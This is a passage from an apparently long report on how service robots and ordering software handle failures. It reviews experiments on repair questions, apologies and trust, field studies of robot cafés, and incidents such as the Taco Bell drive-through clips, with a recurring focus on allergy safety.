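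Telling customers what the robot heard can also waste their time. One participant asked ARI to be quick, and the recogniser added the meaningless words "find 500". The robot understood that he was in a hurry but still asked him to explain "find 500", an error that would not have affected his meal.

### Asking a different question

People who cannot understand each other often avoid asking the other person to repeat something. Skantze (2003), in *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, paired eight users with eight operators. Each user had to find a department on a simulated campus, using directions from an operator who had a map. The operator could not hear the user and instead read the output of a speech recogniser, which got about 42% of the words wrong.

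When the text made no sense, operators were about equally likely to carry on with the directions, say they had not understood, or ask a new question about the task, such as whether the user could see a restaurant sign. Only asking a new question led to significantly fewer non-understandings at the next utterance.

Users felt less successful the more often an operator reported not understanding them. How often the operator actually failed to understand had no such effect, and in interviews most users said that the operator had almost always understood them. Skantze concluded that systems should ask relevant questions instead of saying that they have not understood.

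That advice works better for giving directions than for handling allergies. The operators could guess where a user was and soon learn from the next landmark whether they were right. A customer who wrongly believes that the robot has understood "no milk" has no such check until she tastes the drink. The operators also chose their own responses, so they may have asked new questions mainly when they had understood a little and could guess the rest. The café can still use Skantze's finding that a specific question can repair a gap without sounding like a complaint. For example, asking "Would you like oat milk or cow's milk?" moves the order forward and gets the missing fact.

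Henderson, Matheson and Oberlander (2012), in *Recovering from Non-Understanding Errors in a Conversational Dialogue System*, tested similar ideas with 58 people in Edinburgh. Participants talked about three exhibits with a tour-guide program that was meant for a robot but ran on a laptop. If the guide had gone three questions without a real failure, the software discarded what the participant had said and treated it as a non-understanding.

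One group met a guide that could only ask them to repeat the question. For another group, the guide mixed several responses. It might offer more information about the exhibit, let the visitor choose between two topics, or pretend it had forgotten to mention something interesting. A third group met a guide that had only one of these alternatives and asked visitors to repeat the question when it ran out of material.

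The mixed guide scored higher for communication than the other two. This score combined how well the guide seemed to understand, how smoothly the conversation flowed and how clearly visitors could tell what was happening after a failure. The mixed guide's scores for enjoyment and lack of frustration did not differ significantly from those of the guide that only asked visitors to repeat themselves. Part of the mixed guide's advantage may have come from talking more, which left visitors with fewer questions to ask and the software with fewer chances to fail.

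A café robot can vary its questions, but every one of them has to lead back to the order. A visitor who asks about a sculptor's birthplace may be happy to hear about his bronze casting instead, but a customer who orders an oat latte still needs the drink after hearing about the origin of the beans.

### Three failures in a row

Two related experiments each staged three failures. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025) used video from the researchers' earlier study, in which 26 adults each had a conversation with a robot break down three times in a row. At first, people looked confused and changed how they spoke. Later, they raised their eyebrows, pursed their lips and sounded impatient.

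Liu and colleagues trained software to recognise these signs. It detected whether the robot had already failed with 93.5% accuracy from a person's face, and identified the number of failures with 84.1% accuracy from face, posture and voice. For both figures, the training data included other moments from the same person's video. Accuracy fell to 74% when they trained the software only on reactions to the first failure and tested it on reactions to later ones. They did not test it on people who were absent from the training data, although a café robot meets new customers all day.

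In *Calling for Backup*, Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 59 children aged 8 to 10, nearly all Portuguese. After a few other tasks, a small robot named Simon told each child to ask it to call the researcher. A hidden person made it reply "Sorry I do not understand" three times before it agreed. The robot used no speech recogniser, so the study measures how children react to failure, not how accurately machines recognise their speech.

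The children, much like the adults, had gone from confused to frustrated by the third failure. They took longer to answer each time. Some spoke more slowly or moved closer, and some switched from an order to a request with "please". Many stopped answering for a while or looked around for the researcher, which the adults had not done. Seven adults gave up, mostly after the third failure, whereas some children turned away after the first.

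Parreira and colleagues interpret looking for an adult as sensible problem-solving, and they recommend that robots treat it as a request for human help. But the task probably encouraged it, because the children's goal was to bring the researcher back and going to find the researcher was the obvious shortcut. A child who wanted a hot chocolate might have kept trying the robot longer.

Before and after the failures, the children rated how much they liked and trusted the robot, how well it could talk, and whether they wanted to talk to it again or be its friend. None of the ratings changed significantly. The whole episode lasted only 36 seconds on average, and a longer one might have changed their ratings. Still, a café owner who relies on satisfaction scores could miss frustration that is clearly visible on video.

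### Asking again at the café counter

None of these experiments measured injury, and participants risked little more than some time or a small payment. The samples ranged from 16 to 120 people, and researchers staged many of the failures. A recovery rate also measures only whether a system understood the next utterance, not whether the customer got a safe drink. The experiments can help a designer choose which question to ask, but they cannot show how many questions are safe to ask a customer with an allergy.

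For ordinary orders, which question the robot asks could make a noticeable difference. Suppose the café takes 200 orders a day and the robot fails to recognise 10% of them, the same share as Reimann and colleagues found for utterances. At Bohus and Rudnicky's rates, asking the customer once to repeat would settle about 7 of these 20 orders, and briefly listing the options would settle about 11. These rates come from very different systems, so the owner should measure the café's own.

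The robot's first question after a failure should name the choices, such as oat, soy or cow's milk, and show them on a screen. If that fails too, the customer should be able to tap her choice, because grinder noise, an echo or a stutter does not affect a touchscreen. The limit on repeat requests should be based on how often the robot has asked, even if its software has not registered a failure. At a Taco Bell drive-through, for instance, an ordering system kept asking a customer what he wanted to drink after he had ordered a drink.

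If the customer mentions an allergy, the robot should call the employee the first time it fails to understand them, and pour nothing in the meantime. It should do the same for anyone who turns away from the counter to look for help.

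## Experiments on apologies, replacements and human intervention

After a robot serves a customer the wrong drink, asking her to repeat the order is not enough. The robot can apologise, refund her, make another drink or call the employee. Researchers in marketing and robotics have compared several of these responses, mostly by measuring how people feel about the robot afterwards.

### Double deviations and the recovery paradox

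Service researchers use the term "double deviation" for a failed service followed by a failed attempt to fix it, because the business has twice fallen short of what the customer expected. A café robot commits a double deviation if it responds to a complaint about cow's milk by pouring more cow's milk. *Putting the Dollar Signs on Quality*, a study of service recovery in hotels, attributes the term to Bitner, Booms and Tetreault (1990).

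Three researchers collected about 700 accounts of memorable service from customers of airlines, hotels and restaurants. Staff responses to failures accounted for 43% of the bad experiences and 23% of the good ones. The response clearly matters, but these shares don't measure how much angrier a second failure makes a customer than the first. A hotel study raises the possibility that a poor response to a failure may count for more because it comes second.

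Customers also differ in what they do after a failed repair. *The harmful consequences of failed recoveries in the banking industry* (2011) lists influences on their response, including the size of the original failure, the customer's anger and frustration, and the bank's apologies and explanations.

The service recovery paradox is the opposite claim, that a customer whose complaint a business handles very well ends up more satisfied than one who never had a problem. A 2007 meta-analysis by de Matos, Henrique and Rossi found this effect on satisfaction, but not on customers' intentions to return or on what they told other people. The effect also requires the repair to work. In the earlier example of ten wrong drinks, a remake worked at most 40% of the time, so it would produce more double deviations than successful recoveries.

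### A robot that brings Sprite instead of Coke

*Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010) tested ways for a robot to respond after bringing the wrong drink. The 317 online participants watched a short video of one of two delivery robots, then read a story about Chris, who has a knee injury and asks the robot for a Coke. In most versions, the robot comes back with a Sprite. When Chris points this out, it says "OK", apologises, lets Chris have the drink for free, or offers Chris a choice between sending it back to look again and showing it a picture of a Coke.

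Participants rated how satisfied Chris would be and how willing to use the service again, and gave their own opinion of the robot. All ratings are out of 5:

| Robot's response | Satisfaction | Willingness to use it again | Competence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake to respond to | 4.64 | 4.61 | 4.01 | 3.81 |
| "OK" | 2.16 | 2.66 | 2.99 | 2.84 |
| Apology | 2.46 | 3.06 | 3.27 | 3.01 |
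| Free drink | 2.68 | 2.99 | 3.16 | 2.85 |
| Options | 2.36 | 3.12 | 3.20 | 2.79 |

The free drink raised satisfaction the most, but it restored only about a fifth of the satisfaction lost through the mistake. Options and apologies raised Chris's willingness to return more than the free drink did. None of the responses significantly changed trust. There was no sign of a recovery paradox, but Chris still has a Sprite at the end of every story, so the robot never made an excellent repair.

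Participants nevertheless reported more corrections of the error when the robot had apologised or made an offer than when it had just said "OK". An apology also made the robot seem more competent, although the robot had shown no greater ability to tell cans apart.

These results depended on people's general attitudes to service. Those who value a good relationship with a waiter responded best to the apology and liked the free drink barely more than no response. Those who care most about efficiency preferred the free drink. Lee and colleagues suggest that a robot could guess a customer's attitude from whether they say hello to it.

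In half of the stories with a mistake, the robot warned Chris beforehand that it might find Coke hard to identify. The warning raised trust from 2.73 to 3.01 but left willingness to use the service again almost unchanged. A sign on the café counter saying that the robot sometimes confuses its milks might likewise improve people's opinion of the robot, but it would leave the carton where it is.

Of these responses, the free drink transfers worst to the café. Chris could see that the can was labelled Sprite and decide whether to drink it. An allergic customer who is told she can keep her latte for free has a reason to keep it, and she may drink it if she hasn't yet worked out what is wrong with it.

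### Who should apologise, the robot or a person

*Robot service failure and recovery*, a literature review, divides the ways to recover from a service failure into those a robot starts itself and those that involve a person. Choi, Mattila and Bolton (2021), in *To Err Is Human(-oid)*, compared the two in four experiments with about 200 people each. Participants saw pictures or animations of either a humanoid robot or a plainer one and imagined being its customer.

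In three of the experiments the robot was slow and inattentive. It then apologised, explained that the power had been off that afternoon, or apologised and had a human employee apologise as well. The table shows average satisfaction out of 7, without and with each response:

| Response | Humanoid robot | Plainer robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot apologises | 3.58 → 4.51 | 3.83 → 3.69 |
| The robot explains the delay | 3.59 → 5.04 | 4.38 → 4.46 |
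| An employee apologises too | 4.00 → 4.27 | 3.42 → 4.61 |

The humanoid's own apology and explanation worked, but the plainer robot needed the employee to intervene. These were the only statistically significant changes in the table. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to warmth, because people expect a machine with a face to be friendly and find its apology more sincere. The explanation also raised the share of people willing to return to the humanoid's restaurant from 58% to 85%.

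The café robot is an arm without a face, so on this evidence the employee should apologise rather than the robot. But when the employee in the experiment saw what had happened, she only said sorry and wished the guest a pleasant stay. That was reasonable after a slow check-in, though it is much less than a handoff.

Choi and colleagues conclude that humanoids need little help from staff when they apologise. Their evidence does not support applying this conclusion to wrong orders in a café. Only one experiment included a wrong order, and the two kinds of robot received similarly low ratings in it (2.85 and 2.48). Nobody in that experiment tried to repair the mistake.

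More recently, Huang and Lo (2025) extended the comparison to human staff in *Human vs. robot service provider agents in service failures*. They presented people with hotel failures by a person, a humanoid or a plainer robot, and looked at how forgiving people were and what remedy they expected. They varied who made the mistake, but a café owner needs to know what happens when a person takes over from the robot. To test this, an experiment would compare a customer whose second drink comes from the robot with one whose second drink comes from the employee, and would check what was in both cups.

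### What people say they would have preferred

Another way to choose a response is to ask people who have just experienced a failure. In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) did this with a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency medical supplies that uses speech and lights to direct staff to the right drawer. Of the 41 participants, 12 were healthcare workers using a cart in a hospital, and the others looked for items such as pencils and batteries in a laboratory. A hidden operator made the cart fail by leaving out which drawer to open, pausing for three seconds, pointing to the wrong drawer, or saying it had not understood and asking for a repeat.

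Participants rated their feeling of control at an average of 2.61 out of 5 after failures, compared with 3.61 when the cart worked. Over the session, confusion became less common and frustration more common. Frustration similarly increased when a robot repeatedly failed to understand children.

Participants could pick several responses they would have liked after each failure, and 431 of their 674 picks (63.9%) were for something spoken. Batra and colleagues wrongly describe this share of picks as the share of users who preferred spoken transparency. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the earlier participants could choose anything other than a spoken response.

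Most of these spoken responses were not explanations either. Participants most often chose a clarifying prompt, such as a request to repeat (74 picks). They also chose an admission of error (59), a corrected instruction naming the drawer (45) and a statement of what the robot was doing (42). Bohus and Rudnicky found that asking callers to repeat worked only about a third of the time, so the most popular response may be one of the less effective ones. Batra and colleagues warn that preferences and results may differ. Their participants chose from a list and never tried the alternatives.

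A corrected instruction is more useful than an apology alone because it tells the person what to do next. In a café, the robot could say, "Please don't drink that, it may contain milk." It can say this only if it has some reason to suspect that the drink contains milk, such as a customer's complaint.

### How trust returns, and when it should not

A robot may not need to say anything to regain people's trust. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured trust by giving 326 online participants $10 and asking them to bet $2 at a time on either a robot arm putting a plastic water bottle in the bin or a coin toss. Participants also rated their confidence, which produced a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

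Each participant then watched one of 11 videos and bet again. Some videos ended with a failure, and in others the robot went on to complete the task:

| What the robot did | Change in score after the failure alone | Change if it then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
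| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Made no mistake | – | +1.31 |

The robot never apologised, yet the scores in the last column do not differ significantly from one another. After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, 95% of participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence. Those whose first video showed a failure still scored lower, at 3.88 compared with 4.58, so the failure still had a small effect.

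The middle column is more worrying for the café. A clumsy robot lost the most trust, while one that smoothly picked up the wrong object lost little or none. This difference between types of failure just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence for it is weak. Of the people who saw the flask go into the bin, 42% said that the robot had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table. A robot that pours the wrong milk makes this kind of mistake. The arm moves well and the cup fills to the right level, so the customer sees no reason to doubt the drink.

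Trusting a robot again after a success is reasonable if the success is evidence that the cause of the earlier failure is gone. Violette and colleagues' participants watched the robot do the same task each time, so a success was some evidence about the next attempt. In a café, twenty good black coffees show that the arm and the water heater work, but not that the right carton is in the oat milk's place. A customer who has watched the robot serve the whole queue without trouble may wrongly take this as evidence that it will make her oat latte correctly.

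Repeated failures are harder to put right. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that failed several times and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Denials did worst, and apologies did about as well as explanations and promises. An apology for a third wrong latte is therefore unlikely to fully restore a customer's trust in the robot.

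Robots can also repair trust by redoing the task correctly. Violette and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Lane, Esterwood and colleagues as evidence that this works best when the robot does it automatically. For a drinks robot, that would mean remaking the drink automatically, which may be the least safe response if the cause of the failure persists, even if it restores trust best.

### Stepping back from a dangerous robot

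Few experiments let a robot do anything alarming to people in the same room. *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* (Morales, Carter and colleagues, 2019) describes one at Carnegie Mellon University that used Baxter, a red industrial robot larger than most people. Baxter packed groceries for 64 participants, one at a time. In each session it crushed a bag of crisps or pushed the whole shopping bag onto the floor. It also threatened each participant by throwing a foam potato past their shoulder or waving a cereal box close to them.

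At another point Baxter failed to pick up a box and needed help. Of the 32 people who had not yet seen the worse failures, 26 helped (81.3%), compared with 19 of the 32 who had (59.4%). The difference was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test for a decrease. One participant explained being "ready to dodge any more projectiles", but the second group also reached this point later in the session, so boredom may have played a part.

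During the threatening failures, 53 of the 64 people visibly moved away. Their questionnaires showed no significant difference in overall trust between the types of failure. This does not rule out an effect of danger on trust, because everyone had seen both damage and a threat, leaving no comparison group without them. As in the experiment with children, the questionnaires may have missed something obvious on camera. The setting probably also weakened the reactions, since 31 participants did not believe that the failures were accidents.

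A fallback that relies on customers may therefore stop working after the robot has frightened them. If the café arm has just flung a cup, the next customer is less likely to reach in and straighten a fallen one, and doing so would probably be unsafe. The employee has more reason to approach but needs to be sure the arm will stay still.

### Satisfied customers and dangerous drinks

Nobody in these experiments drank anything the robot served. The researchers measured satisfaction, trust, feelings and willingness to return or help. Those measures are close to what matters when the failure is a cold coffee, because the café has largely repaired it if the customer accepts an apology and a refund.

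These ratings can be misleading when a customer has a milk allergy. An apology may please her and improve her opinion of the robot, but her drink still contains just as much milk. Any response that reassures her before somebody checks the drink could make her more likely to sip it. No experiment described here tested this, but researchers could easily do so with harmless drinks, by counting how many people drink from a suspect cup after an apology, a free offer or a warning.

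Average ratings also hide rare harm. Suppose a café handles 1,000 complaints a year, ten of them from customers with a milk allergy, and collects ratings out of 5. The owner replaces calls to the employee with automatic remakes, which are quicker, and the other 990 ratings rise by 0.1 on average. Even if all ten allergic customers' ratings fall from 5 to 1, the overall average rises by about 0.06. In practice it would rise slightly more, because customers who become seriously ill are unlikely to submit a rating.

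The order of the response matters as much as its wording. When the robot calls the employee about a possible allergy, it should also immediately tell the customer not to drink. The apology and refund can follow, preferably from the employee. To find out whether this works, the owner should record how long the customer kept the first cup, whether she drank from it, and whether the next drink contained what she had ordered.

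## Field studies of robots serving the public

Businesses rarely publish records from their service robots, but researchers have left robots in hallways, cafés and shops for days or weeks and watched what happened. People in these places can reach into the machine, look at their phones or walk away. Field studies separate causes less well than experiments do, but they include failures that researchers didn't plan.

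### A coffee robot in a university hallway

In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, six hours a day. Customers ordered on a touchscreen, and the arm opened a capsule machine, put in a capsule, placed a cup, pressed the button and delivered the drink on a turntable. The researchers came by only to restock it when no participants were there.

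The team recorded 39 complete interactions with 49 people. Of these interactions, 26 involved one person and 13 involved groups of two to seven. Participants encountered 43 errors across 25 interactions.

The researchers had programmed four of the error types themselves. At random, and at most once per coffee, the robot would:

- leave out the capsule
- leave out the cup
- not press the brewing button
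- fail to pick up the cup when the coffee was ready

The robot corrected all of these planted errors, so customers still got their drinks. It didn't have to detect them, because its own program had introduced them. It had no automatic correction for unplanned errors, such as inserting a capsule badly or not responding. A café robot's real failures would mostly be unplanned, so the planted errors make recovery look easier than it is.

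### From a dropped capsule to a cup of hot water

The robot did not immediately recover from 22 of the 43 errors. An error like this can become a propagated error, which the robot carries into its later steps because it does not notice it. In one interaction, the robot dropped a capsule on the floor and then carried on:

| What the robot did | What it needed for the step to work |
|---|---|
| Went through the motions of inserting a capsule | A capsule in the gripper |
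| Closed the machine | A capsule in the machine |
| Brewed, and produced hot water | A capsule in the machine |

The robot's only movement error was dropping the capsule. The arm then went to the right place, the machine closed and the water ran through, all without a capsule, because no step checked the result of the one before. A sensor in the gripper could have detected the missing capsule at once. A sensor that checked only whether the cup was full at the end would not have distinguished the hot water from coffee.

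The participants often noticed what the robot had missed. They reacted again to 14 of the 22 errors (63.64%) as the consequences unfolded, and in nine of those cases their reactions became more explicit. Somebody in the group that saw the capsule fall first said "Oh no" and then predicted that the machine would not brew without it. The robot's microphone recorded remarks like this, but the team had switched off the software that would have let the robot respond to speech.

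A customer can easily tell that a cup of hot water is a mistake. A similar chain of errors would be harder to spot if the café robot dropped a cleaning cloth. It might move its empty gripper along the steam wand, record the wand as clean and then froth oat milk with it. A customer with a milk allergy would then get a drink that looked right but contained traces of cow's milk.

### Customers who reach in to help

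Thirteen interactions contained more than one error. In nine of them (69.23%), someone physically helped the robot, for example by fetching a cup for the coffee machine. In six (46.15%), people disengaged by looking at their phones, reading the consent forms or walking away. At least two interactions must have included both.

Participants helped after 44% of errors. People may not help every robot as readily, since those who had seen Baxter throw things were less inclined to help it. Stiber and colleagues left out a barrier partly to avoid making their robot seem dangerous. There were signs against tampering with it, but signs are easy to ignore when a cup is missing and the coffee is about to pour.

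If a cup is missing, the customer loses a coffee, but a customer who reaches in to replace it could burn their hand. The moving arm, closing lid and hot water are a danger only because the robot carries on after its mistake. If the robot had stopped the coffee machine, put its arm at rest and asked for help, the customer could have placed the cup safely.

Some of the help also caused further errors. The robot could not recognise what people had done, and they didn't realise they had done it wrongly, so they blamed the robot for the result. Stiber and colleagues do not say how often this happened. This pattern could easily become an escalation loop, in which an error prompts help that causes another error, which prompts more help.

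Even correct help can go wrong if the robot is about to fix the problem itself. If the café robot forgets a cup and a customer puts one under the spout, the robot may then fetch the missing cup and push it into the one already there. A short announcement, such as "I missed the cup and I'm getting one now", would give the customer a reason to wait. Unnoticed help is worse with cartons, because a customer who picks up two fallen cartons and puts them back in each other's places will affect every later order.

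### When the robot can safely resume by itself

Stiber and colleagues' robot had an intrusion detector to prevent collisions. A webcam filmed the arm's working area, and software checked the video for hands. When it detected one, it paused the arm, and a loudspeaker played an instruction to move the hand. The robot resumed automatically once the hand was gone.

For this to be safe, nobody can be within the arm's reach and every object has to be where the robot's program expects it. The detector checks for people imperfectly, because it relies on them entering the area with at least a hand. It might miss a child's head, or a hand hidden behind the coffee machine. It doesn't check whether the objects are in place.

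ISO/TS 15066 permits automatic resumption, which suits cases where a customer only points at a dropped capsule, because the robot can continue once the finger is gone. It is less suitable if she has put a new capsule in the machine, because the robot's next movement may then be wrong. The detector receives much the same picture in both cases.

The café robot could compare pictures of its work area from before and after the pause, and continue only if nothing had moved. If something had moved, or the camera's view was blocked, it should call the employee, who would discard the drink and check the cartons. If the customer has an allergy, the robot should call the employee after any intrusion, because a picture cannot show a drop of milk from somebody's fingers.

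Pausing the arm may not stop the coffee machine. If the customer reaches in because the cup is missing, hot coffee could keep running over her hand while the arm is paused, so the detector should also shut off the water. Stiber and colleagues do not report how often their detector missed a hand or paused for no reason, so we cannot tell from the deployment how reliable it was.

### Customers as error detectors

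People visibly reacted to 42 of the 43 errors (97.67%). A robot that could interpret these reactions might discover failures for which it has no sensor. The difficulty is that people also react to much else:

| Reaction | After an error (share of errors) | At other times (share of interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping | 44% | 0% |
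| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The two columns count different things, so they can be compared only roughly, but smiles are clearly of little use for detecting errors. A grimace is a much better sign, but participants grimaced after only about one error in five. Physical help is the clearest sign, but it comes only when someone has already reached into the machine.

Some participants also mistook correct behaviour for errors. The robot gripped cups tightly to avoid dropping them, and used two at a time so that they would not be too hot to hold. If it had stopped whenever somebody looked alarmed, it would have stopped even when it was working as designed.

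Groups said something informative about 22 of the 23 errors they met, such as describing the symptom or guessing the cause, while people on their own did so for three of 20. But groups also produced about four irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with one every ten minutes from people on their own. Phones hid faces and took people's attention. When the robot was not making an error, participants filmed it in 44% of interactions and used their phones for other things in 38%. Software trained on staged speech failures, where each person faces the robot alone, would have to cope with groups, irrelevant talk, hidden faces and distracted users.

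Participants first reacted visibly an average of 18.8 seconds after they could first have recognised an error, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. A few very long delays probably pulled the average above most people's reaction times. But a safety system has to allow for slow reactions too, and even 18.8 seconds may be long enough for a robot to close the machine and start brewing.

Customers also can't react to cow's milk they can't see. The café robot could pause and check its work when a customer looks alarmed, but a calm face is no evidence that the drink is safe.

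### Daily repairs in robot cafés

In *Coffee, Tea, Robots?*, Kamino and Šabanović (2023) observed six robot cafés in Japan and examined how staff presented the robots to the public, including how they handled malfunctions. According to Stiber and colleagues, who cite the study, workers there often met errors daily and had to work out the repairs themselves. Owners should therefore allow for repairs when deciding how many staff a robot café needs. The failure rate is unclear, since one error a day could mean one drink in 20 or one in 500.

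Kamino and Šabanović argue that the way cafés handle malfunctions helps make robots socially acceptable, as do the cafés' atmosphere and the way staff talk about the robots. Tokyo Updates' *An Experimental Café in Nihombashi where Avatar Robots Facilitate Human Connections* describes a café where people control the robots remotely. When a robot gets lost and spins in circles, the article treats it as part of the charm. That is a good way to deal with a harmless failure, but employees who are used to laughing off a robot's quirks might take a complaint about milk less seriously than they should.

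Workers who have to invent their own repairs may also settle for whatever gets the robot moving again. Wilson, Robb and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Coffees*, describe a robot barista whose start-up instructions lacked a step. The staff found a switch at the back that reset the robot, which one of them described as "job done". Resetting is sensible when a program freezes, but after a complaint about milk it might clear the warning and leave the wrong carton in place.

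Cafés can't easily learn from each other's repairs. The article *Expect the Unexpected* (2021) describes how hard it is to find out which failures robots have and how to fix them, and criticises companies for prioritising the appearance of perfection.

*Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes a better arrangement at a hat shop in Japan. One person in the shop had a manual of typical errors and could stop the robot if a child ran towards it. A remote expert dealt with anything else, such as a disconnected sensor cable. The expert often couldn't find the cause of a problem quickly, and gave the shop a temporary solution while searching the robot's logs. In a café, the temporary solution should include a list of drinks the robot must not make until somebody has found the cause.

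### Robots that kept going

In Wilson and colleagues' study, a robot barista called Basil worked for five weeks in the bistro of a housing complex for people over 50 in Stockton, England. It served 44 coffees to 32 people, 23 of whom used it only once. At lunchtime, residents could hardly hear it and it seemed to struggle to hear them. Staff recalled that Basil often repeated itself and that residents would say it didn't matter and leave.

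The noise continued throughout lunch, so repeating a sentence at the same volume was unlikely to help. One resident never got a coffee because the robot, Basil, could not hear him. It is unclear how many others gave up for this reason. Only five residents gave exit interviews, and they also mentioned lukewarm coffee, slow service and not drinking much coffee anyway. Basil was supposed to free staff to spend time with residents, but staff had to repeat its words, help people with its tablet and restart it.

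An earlier study of a robot barista, *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), describes a failure that waiting could have fixed. The coffee machine rinsed itself for 20 seconds at unpredictable times. If this happened during an order, the machine sent the robot a "service unavailable" error. Three quick retries would probably all have failed, but one after half a minute would probably have worked. If the robot had called an employee at the first error, it would have interrupted them unnecessarily.

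Sometimes only part of a robot stops. Porfirio and colleagues recall a help desk in 2019 where a rare software fault froze a small humanoid's conversation while its arms kept gesturing. Somebody was usually nearby to reset it. One day the robot was left unsupervised for several hours, and a team member returned from a meeting to find its joints overheating. The team let it cool, restarted it and put it back to work without fixing the fault, because they judged that they would lose little more than some data if it failed. They needed several more days to find and fix the cause.

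That decision was defensible for a small robot that talked about parking. The café arm needs a stricter rule because it handles hot drinks. If its ordering program stops responding, a separate timer should bring the arm to a safe state, even if the program that moves the arm still works.

### Calls for help that staff miss or avoid

A robot can also repeat its requests to the staff. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) observed delivery robots in two districts of Seoul for more than 120 hours and interviewed people at 15 participating businesses. Shop workers had to carry orders outside and load them into the robots. If they were slow to open a robot's lid, an app kept beeping and they got a phone call. One worker who was alone at the counter could not keep up.

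The alerts repeated because the worker was busy, and each one distracted the worker further. Some shops sensibly stopped accepting robot orders at their busiest times. A café robot should send one clear alert that stays on the screen, and use different sounds for a possible allergy and an empty cup dispenser.

Operators in ordinary clothes followed the robots through the streets and dealt with problems, while trying to stay out of customers' sight. A customer receiving a parcel might therefore believe that the robot had managed alone. An owner considering buying a robot because of a public trial should ask how many people followed it.

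*Co-Working with Machines*, a University of Central Florida summary of interviews with 42 restaurant employees, reports less physical strain when working with robots, but also frustration, resentment and fear of losing jobs.

Staff may also hold back when a customer needs them. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *From Metrics to Meaning*, studied a talking robot at the entrance of a Japanese bedding shop for 12 days, divided equally between three set-ups:

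| Set-up | People who stopped | Approached by a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 147 | 29 (19.73%) |
| Robot | 328 | 44 (13.41%) |
| Robot on a display stand | 497 | 24 (4.83%) |

In interviews, clerks said they did not want to interrupt the robot and found it hard to judge when to step in. These difficulties explain only part of the fall in the percentages. The robot also attracted many children, who were unlikely to buy a bed. With the robot alone, clerks approached more people than before. But with the robot on the display stand, they made slightly fewer approaches, although more than three times as many people stopped as with no robot.

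Song and colleagues recommend making the handoff visible, for instance by having the robot announce that a clerk will take over and show staff a one-sentence summary of the conversation. They add that some customers may dislike hearing a robot call a clerk, so a shop should adapt the signal to its setting. In the café, an employee who sees the robot apologising to a customer might assume that it is handling the problem. So after warning a customer not to drink, the robot should announce that the employee is coming and then stop talking. The employee's screen should show "milk allergy, possible cow's milk, order 52", so that the employee can start by asking the customer whether she has drunk any.

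## Incident reports from restaurants, streets and shops

Researchers who watch a few robots for a few weeks rarely see a serious accident. News stories, company filings and court judgments cover rarer and worse failures, but they usually describe them from the outside and after the event. In several of these cases, a machine ran into a problem and then carried out its default response, as Churi did at the Henn na Hotel. Many of the sources give too little detail to confidently separate any harm the machine's response added from the original harm.

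### Taco Bell's drinks question

The American fast-food chain Taco Bell began using voice software to take drive-through orders in 2023, and had installed it at more than 500 restaurants by 2025. The software talks to customers much as a café robot does, though it has no body. BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* describes a clip in which a man orders a large Mountain Dew, a soft drink, and the software keeps replying, "and what will you drink with that?"

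The software had probably failed to enter the Mountain Dew as a drink, and its default was to ask for whatever seemed to be missing from the order. Asking once more would have been reasonable unless the cause was persistent, such as a drink listed under the wrong heading. The repeated questions wasted the man's time and made him angry. If the software had dropped the question, he would have lost a drink at most, and he could have asked for it at the window. The clip does not show what the software recorded, so viewers cannot tell whether it misheard him or filed the drink wrongly.

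In another clip, a customer asks for 18,000 cups of water. The BBC reports that this seemingly crashed the system, but BroBible's *Taco Bell Reconsidering A.I. In Drive-Thrus After Backlash And Viral Pranks* describes a failed attempt that ended when an employee took over. Cyber Daily's *Taco Bell weighs up AI rollback as drive-through ordering delivers mixed results* (2025) adds that the customer wanted to force a person to step in. None of these accounts shows that the restaurant accepted the order. If an employee did take over, handing over to a person worked, and the only harm was a short delay.

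Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, responded that the company would think carefully about where to use the software. He suggested that people might take orders better than the software at busy restaurants, and promised to coach staff on when to step in.

By November 2026, Taco Bell had expanded the order-taking system to more than 900 restaurants and planned to reach 1,500 by the end of the year, according to *Taco Bell Put AI in 900 Drive-Thrus* (Small, 2026). The chain's owner reported a 6% rise in drive-through satisfaction. The software's supplier, Omilia, says that restaurants using it get no more complaints than those without it. Both companies benefit from good results, but their figures cover far more orders than the two clips do.

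Larger orders also raised sales by about 1.5% at these restaurants, and one suggested reason is that the software always offers a side dish. Asking about drinks helps sell them, so a company has a reason to keep the question in the program. The company could still limit it to once per order.

Mystery shoppers, who pose as customers, provide a more independent count. PYMNTS' *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* reports that they saw AI complete 40% of orders at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's without help from an employee, double the share a year earlier. Employees stepped in on the other 60%. Some of this help may have prevented repetition like that in the Mountain Dew clip, but the figure does not separate such cases from routine help, or Taco Bell from the other two chains.

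### A patrol robot's emergency button

In 2019 a fight broke out in a park in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles. Cogo Guebara ran to the park's patrol robot, a Knightscope K5 about five feet tall with "POLICE" on its body, and pressed its emergency button. The robot told her to "step out of the way". She kept pressing the button and crouched in front of the camera in case the robot needed to see her face. NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reports that a man with her then dialled 911. The robot continued along its route, pausing occasionally to ask visitors to keep the park clean.

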